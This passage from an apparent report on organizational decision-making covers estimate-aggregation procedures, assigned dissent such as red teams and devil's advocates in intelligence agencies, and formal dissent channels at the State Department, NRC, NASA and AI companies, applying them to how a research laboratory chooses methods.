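2. Each person in turn reads out one idea, and the leader lists it where all can see it. They go round until nobody has any left.
3. The group discusses every idea on the list, mainly to clarify and evaluate it.
4. Everyone votes or ranks the ideas in private, and the leader adds up the results.

In estimate-talk-estimate, people write down an estimate, discuss the question face to face and then privately write a second estimate. The group's answer is the average of the second estimates. *When oracles fail* credits the procedure to David Gustafson and colleagues (1973). Some older papers call it the nominal group technique, so their results for "nominal groups" are about private estimates made before and after a conversation.

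The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a modern method that combines independent judgment with discussion. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues describe it in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*. Each person first investigates a question alone. For the probability of an event, they give a lower bound, an upper bound and then a best estimate, because thinking about the bounds first should improve the best estimate. They then see the others' figures and discuss the differences with a facilitator's help. Finally, each person gives a second estimate anonymously, and the facilitator combines these mathematically. The protocol doesn't aim for consensus, so any remaining disagreement stays on record.

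None of these procedures requires a laboratory to hide results. They withhold only opinions, and only until everyone has given a first answer.

### How the procedures compare

Gustafson and colleagues asked people to judge, from someone's height or weight, how much more likely that person was to be a man than a woman. They compared estimate-talk-estimate, Delphi, discussion followed by individual estimates, and averaging the estimates of people who had no contact. Estimate-talk-estimate came closest to the true ratios and Delphi did worst. Seaver describes two later studies with similar designs that found small differences or almost none. The measure may explain part of this discrepancy, because odds of 20 to 1 and 40 to 1 look very different but correspond to probabilities of 95% and 98%.

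A broader review by Gene Rowe and George Wright, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), is more favorable to Delphi. Delphi was more accurate than a plain average of separate judgments in twelve studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. It was more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five comparisons, less accurate in one, and tied in two. The review found no consistent advantage over other structured procedures. These counts also don't measure the size of the differences, and Rowe and Wright warn that laboratory versions of Delphi differ a lot from the original.

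*A Test of the Nominal and Delphi Techniques* (Boje and Murnighan, 1978) found that simply averaging independent judgments could work as well as group methods, or better. The 324 students worked on four problems, including estimating the diameter of Jupiter (about 86,800 miles). Students working alone gave an average of 119,600 miles at first and 136,600 on their third try. Delphi groups went from 95,990 to 173,100, and face-to-face groups went from 154,000 to 198,600. Members became more confident over time. Those in face-to-face groups rated their method most favorably, although it was the least accurate.

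Seaver had ten groups of four answer general-knowledge questions under five arrangements. On questions with two possible answers, a simple average of the private probabilities scored 0.562 before contact and 0.577 afterwards, where 1 is perfect. That difference wasn't statistically significant. The average member improved more, from 0.494 to 0.541. Contact also made the groups' probabilities more extreme and less well calibrated, meaning that they were a poorer match for how often the groups were right.

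A laboratory can therefore get much of the benefit just by collecting and averaging private estimates. A second round is worth the time mainly when people have different information to exchange.

The evidence for working alone first is stronger when people need ideas rather than estimates. In a 1958 experiment at Yale, Donald Taylor, Paul Berry and Clifford Block compared groups of four who brainstormed together with sets of four who worked alone. After duplicates were removed, the combined lists of those who worked alone had nearly twice as many ideas as the groups' lists. In 1987 Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe traced much of the groups' shortfall to waiting for a turn. They found that people in separate rooms produced far fewer ideas when lights let only one of them speak at a time.

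Silent writing may do more for exploratory diversity than any method of averaging, because an organization can't test an approach that nobody mentions. However, the number of ideas doesn't show how good they are.

### Does discussion destroy useful disagreement?

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had recorded in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles, in groups of twelve, and answered each question five times. Between answers they saw the group's average, everyone's estimates or nothing. They earned money for accurate answers but not for agreeing with each other.

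When the students saw other people's estimates, the spread of their own estimates shrank greatly, but the group's error did not fall significantly. The true value also ended up closer to the edge of the group's range, and the students became more confident. A director who received twelve similar figures from such a group could easily mistake the agreement for evidence that the figures were accurate.

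But by the identity, if the spread shrinks and the group's error stays the same, the average member must have become more accurate. Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, examined this in 2,236 group trials from six experiments, including the one in Zurich. Estimates became more alike in 90% of the trials. People were more likely to improve or stay the same than to get worse, even in groups whose average got worse, and those who were usually the most accurate also tended to benefit. The results were weakest in groups where a few central people had most of the influence. When such a group's average got worse, members who revised their estimates were about as likely to get worse as to improve.

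The effect on the group's average is much less reliable. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) found that discussion improved the average in 55% of trials in older data and 54% in a new experiment, neither clearly different from chance. Exchanging only numbers improved it in 61% of the older trials but 45% of the new ones. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed data from 2,885 people and attributed such conflicting results to how far a few people dominate and what the group believed at the start.

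One way to get both benefits is to hold several separate discussions. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017), small groups debated questions independently and agreed on answers. The average of as few as four of these answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual estimates.

More accurate beliefs don't keep approaches diverse, though. As in the example of the sixteen boxes, researchers who agree may all choose the same project unless the laboratory assigns them different ones.

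### Choosing research directions

Each of these procedures should use a question that people will interpret the same way and whose answer can be checked later, such as "What is the chance that method B beats our current system by two points on this test within three months, using this much computing power?" "Is method B promising?" is a poor question because people can disagree about what "promising" means, and nobody can check the answers. The laboratory can ask separately what B would cost and how much a success would be worth. Before asking any of these questions, it should have people silently write down candidate methods, so that they don't assess only the director's favorites.

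The director should submit estimates anonymously, along with everyone else. In a small laboratory, people may still recognize each other's arguments.

After the first round, everyone should see all the estimates and the reasons for them. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021), in *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information*, found that accuracy improved about as much when people saw only the average as when they saw every estimate. But in Zurich, the true value moved further from the center of the group's range when students saw only the average. The director should also receive all the final estimates, because an average of 30% could mean that everyone estimated 30% or that the laboratory is deeply divided.

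The median is safer than the ordinary average for costs and other quantities that people may misjudge by a factor of ten. Switzerland recorded 198 murders in 2006. The students' first estimates had a median of 170, but a few enormous ones raised the average to 838.

Averaging puts a proposal with one strong supporter at a disadvantage. Suppose six of seven judges give B a 5% chance of success, while the seventh, who has worked with similar methods, gives it 65%. B's average is 13.6%, lower than that of a proposal everyone rates at 15%. The supporter may know something the others don't, so the facilitator should send that person's reasons to everyone before the second round. If three of the others then raise their estimates to 25%, the average becomes 22%. If nobody changes their estimate, the director at least knows that they have considered the argument.

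The proposal may deserve a test even then. A laboratory could rank proposals both by average and by highest single estimate, and pay for a short trial of the top proposal on each list. This method rewards exaggeration unless the laboratory also scores people's estimates once the results are in. Seaver paid people according to such a score. Someone who claimed to be certain gained a dollar if right and lost three if wrong, and less extreme claims had smaller stakes. Under this rule, a person who believes a proposal has a 65% chance of success can expect to gain 9 cents by reporting 65% and to lose 40 cents by claiming certainty. Internal forecasting markets create a similar incentive through prices.

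### When all the judges have read the same results

Private judgments aren't independent if everyone formed them from the same data. In the opening example, the whole laboratory saw A's lucky start, so a secret ballot the next morning would probably have favored A by a wide margin, even though nobody had pressured anyone.

Suppose each judge's estimate is typically off by 10 percentage points. If the errors are unrelated, averaging seven estimates reduces the typical error to 3.8 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, it falls only to 8.1, and adding judges can't bring it below 7.7. Discussion doesn't necessarily cause such correlation. Hanea and colleagues tested IDEA in a forecasting tournament with 150 participants over four years and report that the correlation between group members' answers was effectively the same before and after discussion.

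Burgman (2026), in *Risk and expert judgment*, recommends independent data as well as diverse people and anonymous judgments. A laboratory could collect estimates before it releases a new batch of results, or include some judges who haven't seen the internal results. It could also give judges different test runs and have them write down their estimates before discussing them. Judges should say which results they relied on, so that the director doesn't treat estimates based on the same runs as independent evidence.

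## Assigned dissent and contrarian units

A private ballot brings out only the disagreement that already exists. If everyone in a laboratory honestly prefers method A, a director who wants to hear the case against it has to assign someone to make it. According to Marchio's *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (2023), the Catholic Church created such a role in the late sixteenth century, when Pope Sixtus V wanted an official to gather every argument against declaring a candidate a saint. People came to call this official the devil's advocate.

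Organizations now assign dissent in four main forms.

| Form | Who appoints it | What it reads | Whom it reports to | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | The chair of a meeting or the head of a project | The plan and the evidence for it | The group making the decision | Objections |
| Red team | The leader whose plan needs testing | Often only what an opponent could know | That leader | An attack on the plan, or a forecast of what an opponent would do |
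| Competing analysis team | A senior leader or an outside board | The same evidence as the original team | Whoever will choose between the answers | A second complete answer |
| Permanent contrarian unit | The head of the organization | Everything, including drafts | The head of the organization | Regular challenges to current views |

People use the terms "red team" and "devil's advocate" loosely. *Intelligence Supervision*, a review by the Israeli think tank INSS of a book on Israel's contrarian unit, notes that the book prefers "red team" for what the unit does.

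How much the critic should read is disputed. Richard Shryock, who led the American inquiry into why US intelligence had failed to foresee the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, wanted a challenger who "does not read every scrap of current intelligence" and so wouldn't share the analysts' preconceptions. But analysts can easily dismiss a critic who has missed something, and INSS describes this as a recurring problem for the Israeli unit. A laboratory could give the critic all the raw results at the start but withhold the favored team's interpretation until the critic has written their own.

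### Assigned and real disagreement

Assigning a critic seems to be better than having none. A 1990 meta-analysis of experiments by the management researcher Charles Schwenk found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who didn't, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003).

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared assigned critics with real ones. In their experiment, described in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), each participant discussed a compensation case with three other people. Two agreed with the participant that the compensation should be low. The third also agreed in some groups, but argued for high compensation in others. The experimenters scripted all the arguments, and the dissenter's were the same whether participants believed the dissenter meant them or was playing devil's advocate. Participants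 then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had heard a devil's advocate mostly thought of further support for their original view.

B's words never changed, so the difference must have come from what participants believed about B. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* (Behavioral Scientist), Nemeth says that nobody can really argue with someone who is pretending.

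*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) found that authentic dissenters with no assigned role led groups to more and better solutions than devil's advocates did. This was true whether the group knew that the advocate believed the assigned position, knew that the advocate didn't, or knew nothing about the advocate's opinion. A director who finds a real doubter should therefore probably let that person object without assigning them the role, since announcing someone as devil's advocate gives everyone a reason to take them less seriously.

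*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), by Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, tested 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups all three members had privately preferred the same option, while in others one disagreed with the other two. Half the groups of each kind used devil's advocacy. The researchers measured how much each group favored information that supported its preferred option. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than devil's advocacy did, partly by making the groups less confident.

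The experiment had only 67 groups, with about 33 on each side of a comparison. It could reliably detect only fairly large differences, of roughly 0.7 standard deviations or more, so it can't rule out a modest benefit from devil's advocacy. It also measured what people chose to read, though De Dreu and Weingart describe its result as better decisions.

Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues later measured decisions in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*. They gave 135 groups of three a choice among four job candidates and divided the facts so that no member could identify the best candidate without learning what the other two knew. Groups that started out agreeing on a worse candidate hardly ever found the best one. Groups that started out disagreeing did better, even when no member had preferred the best candidate. So a dissenter can help a group even when wrong, because disagreement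 leads the others to share facts they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

A director can use the private estimates described in the last section to find people who really disagree. If one person in twenty gives method B a high chance of success, that person belongs on the panel that reviews method A. The director needs an assigned critic mainly when no such person exists.

### How little anyone has measured

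Intelligence agencies teach devil's advocacy and red teaming among their "structured analytic techniques," step-by-step methods meant to expose assumptions and bias. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a RAND review (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016), found that none of the agencies studied routinely measured whether the techniques improved their analysis. The agencies checked samples of their reports for quality but didn't try to assess whether the reports had been right.

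The few experiments gave mixed results. In a 2000 study of military analysts, structured testing of hypotheses clearly improved accuracy in one experiment and did little in another. A 2004 study found that a similar technique reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes, but only in people without a professional background in intelligence work. Artner and colleagues also cite academic studies in which devil's advocacy made people more confident in the view they already preferred, which fits Nemeth's results.

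Their own pilot study was more encouraging. In a small sample of intelligence reports, the minority that used structured techniques considered a wider range of outcomes than the rest. But analysts who choose these techniques may be more thorough anyway, or have more time. This is weak evidence for a research laboratory, and it concerns the range of outcomes considered in a report, which is quite different from the range of approaches being tested.

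### The ritual objection

An assigned critic can become a formality. The group listens to the critic's objections and then does what it had already planned to do.

American officials foresaw this when they tried to create their own devil's advocate. In October 1973, after the surprise attack on Israel, the director of central intelligence, William Colby, wrote that analysis needed "an automatic challenge" to the consensus. Colby's staff spent about a year on a proposal, and Marchio reports that most of the managers they interviewed opposed a permanent arrangement. Some argued that role-playing pushes a critic towards more extreme positions, because everyone knows it is an act. One asked what policymakers were supposed to do, besides worry, about an objection that nobody had grounds to think correct.

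The staff also noticed that the arrangements managers found most acceptable were generally the least likely to have any effect. A director who asks project leaders what kind of critic they would like may therefore end up with an ineffective one.

In February 1975, General Samuel Wilson sent Colby a compromise. A devil's advocate would normally work only on papers that were unusually important, clearly controversial or likely to do serious harm if wrong. The advocate would be a senior officer who followed a paper from start to finish and sought out other dissenters. If a mistake could be very damaging, the advocate and the paper's lead officer would report to top leadership in writing. Marchio found no record that Colby acted on the proposal.

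Wilson's limits would also help a laboratory, since people can take three serious challenges a year more seriously than one at every Monday meeting. The laboratory could also require the plan's supporters to answer each objection in writing within, say, two weeks, either by accepting it or by naming a result that would change their minds. "We will drop A if it fails on the larger data set" would count as an answer because somebody can run the test, but "We considered this and remain confident" would not.

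### The critic who always objects

George Carver, who oversaw the main American intelligence estimates, made a different complaint about the proposal. He wrote that majorities are sometimes wrong, but that it would be rash to assume they always are. A critic whose job is to object to everything gives people no information by objecting.

Suppose 5% of a laboratory's favored plans have a serious fault. If the critic objects to every plan, the chance that any given plan is faulty is still 5% after the objection. Now suppose the critic may also approve plans, and objects to 80% of the faulty ones and 20% of the sound ones. By Bayes's rule, the chance of a serious fault after an objection is

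(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 17%

Even this fairly good critic is wrong about five times out of six, but the objections are still worth checking. If an undetected fault would waste a year and a one-week check would reliably find it, checking each objection saves about nine weeks on average for one week's work. A director who remembers only the error rate will stop listening. The laboratory should therefore let its critics say "we looked and found nothing," keep a record of how their objections turned out, and judge that record by what the correct ones saved.

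Rotation is the usual remedy for a critic whom everyone has learned to ignore. A researcher who spends six months as a critic and then returns to ordinary work is harder to dismiss as a professional complainer. But rotation also leaves critics less time to build trust with the people they advise. According to the book that INSS reviews, the Israeli unit was most effective when the head of military intelligence trusted the head of the unit. A laboratory could rotate the junior critics and keep the senior one for several years.

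An organization can also spread the skill of challenging plans across its staff instead of concentrating it in one unit. In 2004, the US Army opened a red-team school at Fort Leavenworth, the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies, which trained officers to question plans while serving on ordinary staffs. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures* favors training all analysts to challenge assumptions over relying on a few contrarians. Training gives an organization more people who can find weak points in a plan, but it doesn't protect them from the commander or director who wrote the plan and may also decide their next promotion.

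### Capture by a faction

The CIA's Team B exercise of 1976 used dissenters who believed what they argued, and part of it went badly for that reason. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, wanted a second opinion on the agency's estimates of Soviet strategic forces. CIA director William Colby deflected the request in 1975, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed to it. Government analysts already working on the estimate formed the A Teams. Bush and a committee of the board chose the members of the B Teams.

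Of the three pairs of teams, those studying Soviet air defenses and missile accuracy worked together constructively and without publicity, according to Marchio. The best-known B Team, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied the much broader subject of Soviet objectives. It produced a long attack on the government analysts, which someone promptly leaked, and opponents of détente with the Soviet Union used it to support their case. Richards Heuer, a leading writer on intelligence methods, later associated the name Team B with "predictable failure and entrenched warfare."

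The sponsors and the way they chose members were the same for all three subjects, so these can't fully explain the difference. The subject probably mattered. Engineers can argue about a missile's accuracy using test data, but there was no way to verify what Soviet leaders ultimately wanted, and that question was already dividing American politics.

The experiments favor authentic dissenters, but they often belong to a faction. A laboratory can reduce the risk that they will favor their own side by fixing the question, the evidence and the test before it chooses the challengers. It can also let the original team choose some of them, so that no single faction fills every seat. Both teams can submit their answers on the same day. The challengers should need the agreement of the person who asked the question before they change it.

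### Access without influence

Israel's military intelligence directorate, Aman, set up its contrarian unit after the 1973 war. The unit's name, Ipcha Mistabra, is Aramaic for roughly "the opposite seems likely." Before the war, Israeli leaders had believed that Egypt and Syria wouldn't start a war they would lose, and analysts had explained away the signs that the two countries were preparing to attack.

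The unit has lasted half a century, but its standing has varied with the attitude of Aman's chiefs. One of them, Tamir Hayman, made it a civilian body. Hanauer and Connell (2024), in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, report that it had shrunk to one civilian and a few reservists, who were supposed to challenge assessments of every threat Israel faced.

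Even so, the unit's head challenged the prevailing view shortly before Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza on October 7, 2023. Most Israeli leaders thought Hamas wanted quiet, but the officer argued that it would soon start a confrontation because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving closer and the rival Palestinian Authority was showing signs of recovery. The officer wrote notes making this argument on September 21 and 26, and both went to decision-makers throughout the military and political leadership. The officer also made the case at an annual assessment meeting on September 26 and to the head of military intelligence the next day. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* takes these dates from a Channel 12 report on a letter the officer wrote that December.

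The unit had a direct route to the top, which reformers usually ask for, and used it four times in a week, but nothing changed. Its notes didn't predict the date or form of the attack, and judging the unit fairly would also require knowing its record of false alarms. Hanauer and Connell doubt that a larger staff would have persuaded leaders so committed to their assumption. As far as they know, a senior commander first asked for a skeptical review in the early hours of October 7.

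A duty to reply would at least have required someone to write down why they thought the unit was wrong. Giving the unit authority to order a test might have helped more. Israel had a copy of Hamas's attack plan, which officials dismissed as an aspiration. Hanauer and Connell suggest that analysts could have played it out in a war game to see whether it was beyond Hamas's abilities. They also report that nobody told analysts to watch for signs that Hamas was putting the plan into practice. Either step would have given the unit evidence to bring to the meeting along with its argument.

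Rival agencies are a possible alternative to a critic inside one agency, but a second agency gave Israel little added protection in 2023 because the two made a correlated error. *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?* (Roll, 2025) recounts that the official inquiry into the 1973 failure blamed Aman's dominance and recommended strengthening research elsewhere in the government. Those reforms mostly didn't last. By 2023, however, Aman shared responsibility for assessing Gaza with Shin Bet, the domestic security service, which believed much the same thing about Hamas.

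### From objections to alternatives

A critic can show that a plan is weak without having a better one, and this may be enough for judging a single plan. The management researcher Richard Cosier compared devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry, in which critics must also propose an alternative plan. Several field studies supported dialectical inquiry, but other studies suggested that devil's advocacy might be better. Cosier thought that people might get the benefits of questioning their assumptions without spelling out an alternative.

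Assigned dissent isn't enough to keep multiple approaches in use. Suppose a critic finds three faults in method A and A's team fixes them. The laboratory now has a better A, but it is still testing only one approach. Good criticism can even speed up premature convergence, since each fault the team fixes makes A look safer.

The CIA's Red Cell came somewhat closer to offering alternatives. Two days after the September 11, 2001, attacks, the agency's director, George Tenet, ordered the creation of a unit that would think unconventionally, and it was at work within days. Its memos were meant "to provoke thought rather than to provide authoritative assessment," as Marchio quotes its charter. Such a memo can show a president a new possibility, which is useful when the organization's product is advice. It is less useful in a laboratory, where someone still has to try method B after reading a memo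 about it.

In the opening example, a critic could have correctly pointed out that ten runs of each method were too few to judge by, but B's record would have stayed at four out of ten until someone ran B again. Reaching a hundred runs would have taken ninety more. If each run takes one machine a day, that is three months' work for one machine or about two weeks' for six. The unit also needs people who know how to make B work, because a clumsy attempt would only confirm what everyone already thinks.

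Few contrarian units have had anything like this. Colby's staff concluded that a separate office would need to be as large as the entire group of officers who ran the main intelligence estimates. A laboratory can start smaller by having its unit develop one neglected approach at a time, with a budget that the favored project can't claim. The unit wouldn't need to work in secret. It could read all of A's results, as long as its leaders judged it on how thoroughly it had tested B and didn't let it drift into improving A.

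People who spend months on B will probably come to believe in it. This would help with Nemeth's problem by making their dissent sincere, but it would also make them poor judges of when to stop. Somebody outside both teams should therefore run the final comparison, using a test chosen before the work began. If B loses after a hundred fair runs, the unit should move its people and machines to the next neglected approach.

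## Formal channels for dissent

A formal dissent channel is a written procedure that lets researchers take a disagreement past their manager to someone who can act on it, without losing their careers. It is meant for researchers who already believe in method B when their manager has chosen method A, so nobody needs to assign them the role of critic.

*Stifling Dissent*, the Project On Government Oversight's 2020 review of six US agencies, found that some dissent channels, such as the State Department's, only report an objection to leaders. Others, such as those at NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, require someone to investigate the objection and reach a decision.

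| | State Department | NRC | NASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may object | Employees who are US citizens | Employees and contractors | Any individual or group, however junior |
| Who must answer | The Secretary's policy planning staff | A senior manager, usually after an expert panel reports | The responsible manager, then higher levels on appeal |
| Target time | 30 to 60 working days | 11 to 21 business days | None fixed |
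| Protection | Ban on reprisals and on negative mentions in evaluations | Ban on reprisals, and someone else can file for the objector | Ban on reprisals |
| Can colleagues read it? | Generally not | They may see a summary while the case is open | The two sides write up the dispute, but there is no central file |

### A message to the Secretary of State

In April 1970, about 250 State Department employees signed a statement against the American bombing of Cambodia. President Nixon wanted to fire them, but the department resisted, according to AFSA, the diplomats' professional association. The department recognized a right to dissent in February 1971 and formally created the Dissent Channel in April 1972 (The Foreign Service Journal, 2023). Officials also hoped to reduce leaks. One of them, William Macomber, said the right of dissent was very important but "we want to keep it in the house."

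The State Department's *Dissent Channel* (1998) reserves the channel for disagreements about foreign policy that people can't resolve in the normal way. Dissenters don't need their supervisors' approval, and ambassadors must promptly transmit a message even if they disagree with it. The policy planning staff sends copies to the Secretary and a few other senior officials and acknowledges the message within two working days. A substantive reply normally follows within 30 to 60 working days, and the Congressional Research Service (2017) gives the same deadline. Few other people are allowed to see the message, so a colleague with the same doubts may never hear about it.

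Diplomats sent an average of almost nine messages a year through the formal channel between 1972 and 2017, with a record of 33 in 1977, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2023). The most famous dissent is slightly older than the channel. In April 1971, Archer Blood, the consul general in Dhaka, and 20 colleagues protested the US government's silence about the Pakistani army's killings in what is now Bangladesh. The government didn't change its policy and recalled Blood.

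Some later messages drew more of a response from leaders. In 2013 the diplomat David Holmes complained that overlapping offices shared responsibility for Afghanistan and Pakistan, and department leaders reconsidered the arrangement. In 2016, 51 officials signed a message about Syria, and Secretary of State John Kerry met several of them. In 2017 more than 1,000 people signed a message against President Trump's first travel ban. After it leaked, the White House press secretary said the signers "should either get with the program or they can go."

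People disagree about how much the channel affects policy. The Congressional Research Service concluded from the few public messages that dissent messages may rarely affect it. The Foreign Service Journal's 2023 account maintains that officials often work dissenters' arguments into later discussions, even when the policy doesn't change at the time. Both could be right. Because the department keeps the messages secret, outsiders mostly know about those that leaked, won an award or are decades old, and these may not be typical.

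Joseph Cassidy used the channel to challenge American strategy in Iraq. He told POGO that he heard much later that his message had merit, but not enough to stop "the train moving down the tracks." A research director with a large program under way could easily respond the same way.

The ban on reprisals protects dissenters only if it is enforced. In the 1990s the department's inspector general confirmed that Jean Kennedy Smith, the ambassador to Ireland, had retaliated against two subordinates for using the channel. Smith received a formal reprimand but stayed in the job.

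### A panel for nuclear engineers

The NRC created its procedure for differing professional opinions in 1980, a year after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island power plant. Under the directive that the NRC (2023) issued, a case goes through these steps:

1. The employee first raises the disagreement informally, unless something prevents this.
2. The employee submits a written statement describing the agency's position, an alternative, and what could happen if the agency ignores it. The statement can also propose members for the review panel.
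3. A program manager checks that the case qualifies and may try to broker an agreement.
4. A panel of experts from outside the dispute studies the evidence and writes a report.
5. A senior manager decides the case and gives reasons.
6. An employee who loses can appeal, usually to the agency's top career official. Contractors can't appeal.

An employee who wants confidentiality can ask a manager to file the case and relay messages. Employees who lose must still carry out the work they disagreed with.

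A separate procedure, called non-concurrence, lets staff object to a draft before the agency adopts it. From 2010 to 2018, staff used it almost 15 times a year, compared with just over three differing professional opinions a year. A laboratory should probably also put most of its effort into the stage before a decision, because keeping three people on method B is much easier than bringing them back after six months on A.

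The NRC's procedure has led to changes. In 2019 an employee's objection about reactor fuel failed at first, but on appeal it led the agency to clarify its policies. Dissenters also receive commendations fairly often.

In a 2016 survey, every respondent who had filed a differing professional opinion reported some negative consequence, such as exclusion from meetings. In a 2013 survey, 75% of respondents who had used non-concurrence said it had led to a worse performance rating. Very few people had used either procedure, and the surveys recorded their beliefs about what had happened, which investigators had not necessarily confirmed. But potential dissenters also have to rely on such accounts when deciding whether to speak up. In an agency-wide survey in 2015, 20% of respondents didn't believe they could raise concerns without fear of retaliation.

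The NRC's own review, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), collected more than 400 complaints about the two procedures. People who had filed objections mostly worried about whether the procedures worked, while the managers who decided cases mostly worried about how much time the procedures took.

The managers have since got much of what they wanted. Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) recommended handling cases faster and matching the effort to each issue's importance for safety. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the NRC cut its target for handling differing professional opinions from 135 business days to between 11 and 21. Staff now rank each case by its importance for safety, check whether the agency has already dealt with the issue, and work on the case full time. Two trial cases took an average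 of 7.5 days, but both were non-concurrences rather than differing professional opinions.

A quick ruling helps a dissenter whose project might end before a slower one arrived. But 21 days may be too short to collect new evidence, such as the ninety further runs B needed in the last section. A laboratory that copied the NRC's deadline would need to let reviewers order a test, and to keep B's team together until the results came in.

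Outside pressure may also make staff less willing to object. In E&E News' *How the NRC lost its independence* (February 2026), three current officials said that the NRC makes major decisions only with the consent of the White House or the Department of Energy. Appealing to the top of the agency is less useful if the real decision is made outside it.

### NASA after Columbia

In January 2003, a piece of foam hit the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers wanted pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers declined to get them. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process* cites the managers' decision and the 1986 launch of Challenger as cases in which dissenting views failed to reach the right people.

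The board that investigated the accident recommended an engineering authority with its own funding and no responsibility for costs or schedules. *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023) describes how NASA responded by giving engineering, safety and medical officials a chain of command parallel to that of the project managers. These officials guide dissenters through the process for raising objections, which NASA renamed Formal Dissent in 2020.

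In NASA's formal dissent process, the two sides first agree on what the dispute is about. Each then sets out its view of the risks, and a manager decides. A dissenter who is still dissatisfied can appeal up the chain to the head of the agency, and POGO learned of at least two cases that went that far. Managers usually hold off on the disputed decision, but they can go ahead by formally accepting the risk. Two cases that one safety manager helped with took four to seven months. People who are afraid to use their names can report through NASA's anonymous safety reporting system, which received at least 808 reports in its first 33 years.

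The separate funding is the most useful part for a laboratory, because people who judge an appeal for method B have a reason to reject it if their budget comes from project A.

NASA's process can also end a disagreement sooner. Hyde and colleagues use "churn" for disputes that drag on because nobody files a dissent to force a decision, or because the dissenter won't accept the result. Engineers building a spacecraft have to settle on one design, but in a laboratory an early ruling between two options could cause premature convergence. A reviewer should therefore also be able to rule that it is too soon to choose.

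NASA still has some of its older problems after two decades of formal channels for dissent. In 2024, thruster faults on Boeing's Starliner capsule led NASA to bring it home without its two astronauts. An investigation released in February 2026 found that years of being close to launch had contributed to "degraded trust with the workforce," according to SpaceQ. The agency's head, Jared Isaacman, called decision-making and leadership the most troubling failure, Scientific American reported. Roberto (2026), in *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, sees many of the barriers to dissent that Roberto and two colleagues found in their study of Columbia.

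### Facts and priorities

Agencies mostly offer a ruling when the dispute is technical. Experts can examine whether a valve will fail in the cold and may be able to test it. A panel of diplomats cannot settle in the same way whether the United States should pressure an ally, because that depends on the government's values and on who has the authority to decide.

An argument about research direction usually contains both technical and strategic disagreements. "Ten runs are too few to show that A is better" is a technical claim, and a statistician can check it in an afternoon. "We should spend a third of our computing power on B" also depends on deadlines, money and how much risk the leaders will accept. A laboratory could send the technical claim to an independent panel and require the director to answer the rest in writing. Otherwise the director can dismiss a sound statistical point by calling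 the whole objection a matter of strategy.

Dissenters also need access to results. A researcher who can't see A's data can't discover that A's lead depends on ten lucky runs. Isolating teams from each other may therefore preserve B while depriving its supporters of their best arguments, and secret work makes the evidence even harder to get. An independent reviewer with access to both teams' results could partly solve this problem.

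Letting colleagues read objections probably helps too. According to Harrison's review, staff survey results improved at the Food and Drug Administration's drug center after it made differing opinions much more visible.

### Open letters in 2025

In March 2025, officers from the State Department and the US Agency for International Development (USAID) used the Dissent Channel to oppose USAID's dismantling, according to The Foreign Service Journal's *Defending Development* (2026). The dismantling went ahead. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) reports that the officers later won an award for constructive dissent, and that one of them said the Secretary of State had publicly denied that the message existed. Rules that the State Department revised in 2026 still mention the channel and exempt messages sent through it from the review required for public statements.

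Staff at several science agencies went public instead. In June 2025, hundreds of employees of the National Institutes of Health supported the Bethesda Declaration to protest canceled grants and political interference in research. The agency's director met some of them in July. In November the agency placed one organizer on leave, though the timing alone doesn't prove that the declaration was the reason.

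The Environmental Protection Agency reacted much more harshly. Within days of a similar declaration, it put about 140 signatories on leave, and later dismissed some of them. In July, about 300 current and former NASA employees supported the Voyager Declaration, which objected to, among other things, weakening the technical authorities who run Formal Dissent. The agency's governing document (NASA, 2023) still included Formal Dissent when it was last revised that December, but NASA reports that its safety advisers listed technical authority among the agency's biggest challenges in their report for 2025.

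An open letter shows staff how many colleagues agree with them, which a confidential message can't do. But it gives managers a list of names, and leaders who agree to its requests would be reversing themselves in public.

### What AI companies and AI laws protect

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the AI company to letting staff anonymously report possible breaches of the policy to the officer in charge of it. The company also promised to protect them from retaliation and to provide a route to the board for complaints about that officer. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows any employee to raise concerns about breaches of the framework or how the company applies it. Employees can also request a summary of a model's test results and of the internal safety group's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive information. Both procedures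 are about keeping safety commitments, and neither entitles a researcher to a ruling on which methods the company should fund.

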